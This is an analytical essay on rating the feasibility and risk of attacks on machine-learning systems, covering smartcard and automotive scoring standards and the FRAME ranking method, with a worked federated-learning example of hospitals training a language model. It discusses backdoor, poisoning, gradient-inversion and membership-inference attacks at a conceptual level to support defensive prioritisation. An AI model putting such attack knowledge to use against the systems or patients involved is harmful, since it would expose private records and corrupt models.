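For smartcards, evaluators use a variant that scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, time can add up to 6 points for the first and up to 10 for the second. This separation would suit federated learning, where researchers often find the attacks. They took years to learn how to recover text from updates, but a contractor who downloads their program needs only the time to run it. GlobalPlatform also calls attacks that scale to many devices catastrophic and notes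 that evaluators have not really considered attacks with several parts. Both remarks apply to a contractor that holds the updates of ten hospitals and can run the same program on all of them.

### The same points for cars

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, adapts this method. It uses the total to rate feasibility, so fewer points mean a higher rating: up to 13 points is high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low.

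The assessor then combines feasibility with impact, which can be negligible, moderate, major or severe, to get a risk level from 1 to 5. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) assigns the same risk level to three combinations: moderate impact with high feasibility, major impact with medium feasibility, and severe impact with low feasibility. A hospital could use a table like this to compare an easy attack that reveals little with a difficult one that reveals entire records.

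The points are less exact than they look. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) explain that the standard recommends three ways of rating feasibility: the points method, a method that uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws, and one that considers only how close the attacker has to get. They expect the three to give different results, and they also expect experts to disagree about the inputs, which a scoring system cannot fix.

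Even the scale for time varies between publications. Röttgermann and colleagues give 4 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives 17, the same as Common Criteria. Suppose an attack takes five months and has 9 points for everything else. It gets 13 points on the first scale, which is high feasibility, and 26 on the second, which is very low. An assessor should therefore record which scale they used as well as the total.

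HEAVENS, another method for cars, leaves time out because its designers considered it less important than the other factors. Röttgermann and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing the two methods on all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases, and HEAVENS was one level higher in 55 and one level lower in 12. However, the comparison needed a value for time, which they set to half the sum of the other points. This excluded attacks that take very long but are otherwise easy, such as one by a contractor who already has the updates and is only waiting for a better method.

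The points also go out of date. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes that assessors rate time and expertise by what experts know on the day of the rating. In its examples, a change in knowledge moves those two factors by up to 16 points. That is enough to take an attack from 29 points to 13, or from very low feasibility to high, without any change to the car. Common Criteria accounts for this when an evaluated component becomes part of a larger product by requiring evaluators to re-examine a known weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit.

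ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes a simpler approach. It gives each attack a maturity level: feasible, demonstrated or seen in use. These levels are easy to keep up to date and require no invented numbers. But they reflect the evidence for an attack rather than its danger, so an attack that a server can carry out in private may never reach the top level, even if many servers do it.

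### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) describe *FRAME*, a method that automatically ranks attacks on a machine-learning system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker and the harm that different failures would cause. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system. The owner needs to know the system but not the research on attacks. FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and calculates a score for each attack on its list.

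It starts with feasibility. Each attack depends on some of 18 factors, such as whether the attacker can alter the training data or see the model's confidence scores. If $M_F(a)$ is the set of factors that attack $a$ depends on, its general feasibility is the product of their scores:

$$F(a) = \prod_{f \in M_F(a)} \text{Score}(f)$$

Multiplication and a set of separate rules together work much like an applicability filter. A missing requirement scores zero, which makes the whole product zero. The rules also exclude attacks that the answers make impossible, such as an attack that needs confidence scores when the system reveals only its decisions.

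FRAME then multiplies $F(a)$ by the ease of triggering the attack digitally, for instance through an online interface, and separately by the ease of triggering it physically, for instance by placing an object in front of a camera. It takes the logarithm of each result and rescales it so that the lowest value among all attacks becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\text{Norm}F(a) = \frac{\log(F(a) + \epsilon) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

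Here $F(a)$ already includes the digital or physical factor, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It is unrelated to the privacy budget, which is also written $\epsilon$.

The next input is a success rate from published experiments. FRAME looks for attacks of the same kind on similar systems. If it finds exact matches, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the requirements step by step and gives less weight to each looser group. If $B_i$ is the average success rate in group $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the estimate is

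$$SR(a) = \frac{\sum_i B_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The likelihood of the attack is $L(a) = \text{Norm}F(a) \times SR(a)$. If the attack works both digitally and physically, FRAME combines the two as $1 - (1 - L_{\text{digital}})(1 - L_{\text{physical}})$. It then multiplies the likelihood by an impact $I(a)$ and by 10, with a maximum of 10:

$$S(a) = \min\big(10 \cdot L(a) \cdot I(a),\ 10\big)$$

Suppose an attack depends on two factors with scores of 0.8 and 0.5. It can't be triggered physically, and the ease of triggering it digitally is 0.5. Its feasibility is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If feasibility on the list ranges from 0.002 to 0.5, the rescaled value is about 0.83, ignoring the tiny number. Suppose the closest published experiments succeeded 60% of the time, and looser matches, which get half the weight, succeeded 30% of the time. The success rate is then (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.5,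 and the likelihood is about 0.42. With an impact of 0.7, the final score is 2.9 out of 10.

### An impact formula that runs backwards

The formula for impact contains an apparent mistake. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number of harms an attack does and with their severity. But the formula they print is

$$I(a) = \prod_{i \in M_I(a)} \big(1 - \text{Score}(i)\big)$$

where $M_I(a)$ is the set of harms and $\text{Score}(i)$ the severity of each. This falls as severity rises. If an attack does two harms with severities of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the severities are only 0.1 and 0.2, it gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An attack whose harm had the maximum severity of 1 would get a risk score of zero.

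Subtracting the product from one would fit the description:

$$I(a) = 1 - \prod_{i \in M_I(a)} \big(1 - \text{Score}(i)\big)$$

The serious attack then has an impact of 0.98 and the minor one 0.28. The software may well use a formula like this, because the published rankings put the harms that owners feared most near the top. An operator who implements the method from the paper should use the corrected version.

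A less obvious problem is that FRAME counts an attack's success rate twice when it accounts for defences. The old score already includes a success rate, but to show the effect of adversarial retraining, which trains a model on examples of attacks, FRAME multiplies that score by the success rate that remains afterwards. If an attack scores 6.0 and retraining reduces its success rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve to 3.0, but the published rule gives 1.8. Even a defence that left the success rate at 60% would cut the score to 3.6. Dividing the new success rate by the old one before multiplying would correct this.

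### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations actually use:

- a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop
- a detector of malicious e-mail
- a system that directs traffic in a mobile network
- a model that ranks images by quality
- a controller for satellite beams
- a classifier of product relevance

People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the top-ranked attacks. Three experts on attacks also discussed each result and rated it together. On average, they rated the rankings 9 out of 10 for accuracy. For individual attacks, their average ratings were 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

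For the review model, the attacker was someone posing as a customer. The highest-ranked attack, which scored 5.984, was to submit many versions of a review and keep whichever appeared highest on the page. Training a substitute model to design such reviews came second with 5.593. Slowing the system down and copying the model each scored less than 3. The shop's staff agreed with this ranking, because manipulated reviews would damage the shop's credibility, while users would soon notice a slow page. For the e-mail detector, privacy attacks ranked much higher, because e-mails are sensitive and the company has to comply with data-protection rules.

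These rankings are plausible, but the test was easy. Everyone saw FRAME's answer before giving an opinion, and people tend to agree with a reasonable list when they have not made their own. Having the experts rank the attacks first and then comparing the two lists would have been a stronger test. The experts also gave one joint rating per question, so the results don't show how much they differed. None of the six descriptions mentions federated training.

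### Where FRAME fits a federation badly

FRAME's success rates come from research papers, and attacks that fail are less likely to get published. Researchers also dispute how realistic such experiments are. A hospital federation that looks up a backdoor attack may get a success rate from a test in which the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients. Since the final score is proportional to the success rate, using 90% when 30% is more realistic triples the score.

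The collection has little data in the areas where a hospital would need it most. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. More than 80% of the recorded attacks aim to make a model produce wrong results, and less than a fifth target privacy. Shapira and colleagues included membership inference and data reconstruction in their search terms, but not federated learning. They used a language model to extract the records from the papers, and when they checked 50 of them, the average accuracy was 0.8.

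Rescaling feasibility causes a different problem, because it compares attacks only with one another. Suppose a list contains two attacks with feasibilities of 0.5 and 0.05. Rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, so the second attack gets a risk score of zero although it is quite possible. If the list also contains an impossible attack, the impossible attack becomes 0 and the second attack rises to 0.63, even though nothing about the second attack has changed. The 0.63 assumes that the tiny constant in the formula is 0.001. With 0.000001, it would be 0.82.

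A federation would run into this problem. Each FRAME questionnaire covers one type of attacker, so the hospitals would need separate ones for the contractor, the members and outsiders. The most feasible attack in each list would get a 1, even if the contractor's was easy and the outsiders' was nearly hopeless, so the hospitals could not merge the lists into one ranking. Shapira and colleagues suggest such a merger for systems with several models, but the same objection applies there.

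FRAME also has no term for the lifetime of the data or for future attack methods. Its factors include how often the owner retrains the model, but only for the effect on poisoning. None of them covers access to individual clients' updates, so FRAME cannot properly represent a server that attempts gradient inversion. The research team can keep the ratings current by adding new papers to the collection, but a hospital using FRAME in 2027 would get no warning of a method that appears in 2032.

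### Ten hospitals and three attacks

The following example combines the useful parts of these methods. The federation is invented and all its inputs are illustrative, though some are loosely based on the experiments described earlier.

Ten hospitals train a language model that summarises the notes of patients with heart failure. A contractor runs the server and receives each hospital's update separately. Every update comes from a single training step on 128 notes. The hospitals will use the model for five years and then train a new one from scratch. They also publish synthetic records based on the same patients, whose diagnoses will still be sensitive in ten years.

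The hospitals want to rate three attacks on what they train and publish this year: gradient inversion by the contractor, a backdoor planted by a member, and membership inference on the synthetic records. All three pass the applicability filter and have the same maturity level, because researchers have demonstrated each of them, but only in simulations, competitions or their own installations.

Using the Common Criteria points and the car standard's bands, the hospitals might rate today's feasibility like this:

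| Factor | Gradient inversion | Backdoor by a member | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over six months: 19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to three months: 10 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 32 | 14 | 20 |
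| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Low |

The backdoor is the most feasible attack, and its rating would be high if it scored one point lower. Gradient inversion is the least feasible, mainly because the contractor would first have to develop a better method.

By year ten, someone may have published programs that let a proficient person carry out either privacy attack within a week on ordinary computers. Gradient inversion would then have 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 points, 25 fewer than before, with 18 of the 25 due to the shorter time. Membership inference would have 1 + 3 = 4 points, so both attacks would have high feasibility. The backdoor attack would be impossible because the hospitals will have retired the model, and its access rating would become "none", as in the manual's example of the weekly key.

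The points describe what would happen if such programs existed, but not how likely that is. They also leave out severity and the attacker's motives. A score can include all of these:

$$R = 100 \times F \times V \times H$$

$F$ is the chance that the attack works with the methods available at the time. $V$ is the chance that someone with the necessary access tries it, which depends on attacker value. $H$ is the severity of the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and falls to 0 when the target no longer matters. An attack that does not apply gets no score. Unlike FRAME's rescaled values, these are absolute numbers, so adding an attack to the list does not change the other attacks' scores.

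| Attack | Date | $F$ | $V$ | $H$ | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | Today | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| | Year ten | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 11.7 | 1 |
| Backdoor by a member | Today | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1 |
| | Year ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Membership inference | Today | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| | Year ten | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 2 |

The 0.65 for gradient inversion is based on an assumed 10% chance each year that someone finds a method that works on these updates, which gives $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ over ten years. The 0.1 for the backdoor is based on an assumed 1% chance at each of the ten hospitals that someone there will attempt it. Membership inference has the highest $V$ because anyone can download the synthetic records, and the lowest $H$ because it reveals only that a person had heart failure, not the contents of the notes.

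### What moves the ranks

Gradient inversion rises from last place to first because of a single input, the chance that the attack works. That input affects the ranking only because the diagnoses are still sensitive in year ten. If they stopped being sensitive after two years, $H$ and the score would both be 0 by then.

The backdoor falls from first to last in the ranking because the model's lifetime ends. This assumes the hospitals train the next model from scratch, as planned. If they start from the old parameters and the backdoor has a 50% chance of surviving, its score in year ten is 3.6 rather than 0.

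Membership inference stays second, although its score doubles. The attack already works to some extent, so new methods have less room to improve it.

Gradient inversion's first place in year ten is far from certain. If the yearly chance were 5% instead of 10%, its $F$ would be 0.40 and its score 7.2, below the 8.0 for membership inference. The order reverses at a yearly chance of about 6%. It would also reverse if the chance that someone tries gradient inversion were 0.1 instead of 0.2. The assessor should therefore report the score of 11.7 with its range and the values at which the order changes.

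Adding hospitals would mostly affect the backdoor's score. If ten more joined the federation with the same 1% chance of an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from about 10% to 18%, and today's score would rise from 7.2 to about 13. Each hospital would have half its present weight in the average, which might make the attack less likely to work, so the hospitals should test a backdoor at the new size before changing $F$.

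### How each position would use the table

Supporters of rating attacks by what works today would use today's rows and address the backdoor first, by limiting the length of updates, auditing the members and testing whether a single dishonest hospital could succeed. Then they would turn to the synthetic records. They would spend nothing on gradient inversion for now, but would rate it again every year. The weakness of this plan is that the rating would change only after a new method appears. If that happens in year four, the contractor may already have four years of updates.

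Those who look at the whole lifetime should take the highest score each attack reaches within the ten years, because using only the rows for year ten would ignore the backdoor while the model is in use. That gives 11.7 for gradient inversion, 8.0 for membership inference and 7.2 for the backdoor. They would start with secure aggregation to keep individual updates from the contractor, since it has to be in place before the hospitals send anything.

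Supporters of the third position distrust every number in the $F$ column. They could replace them all with 1, as if each attack were certain to work:

| Attack | Score today | Highest score in ten years | Score if the attack always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | 0.9 | **11.7** | 18 |
| Backdoor by a member | **7.2** | 7.2 | 8 |
| Membership inference | 4.0 | 8.0 | **20** |

Membership inference now ranks first, so each position puts a different attack at the top. Supporters of the third position would train the generator with differential privacy before publishing any records. They still have to choose epsilon and estimate $V$ and $H$. The gap between 20 and 18 is too small to rank the attacks with confidence.

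The hospitals can combine these plans, but they have to update the table after each step. Secure aggregation would remove gradient inversion of a single hospital's update from the list. The backdoor would then need a new score, because the server could no longer check the length of each update in the ordinary way.
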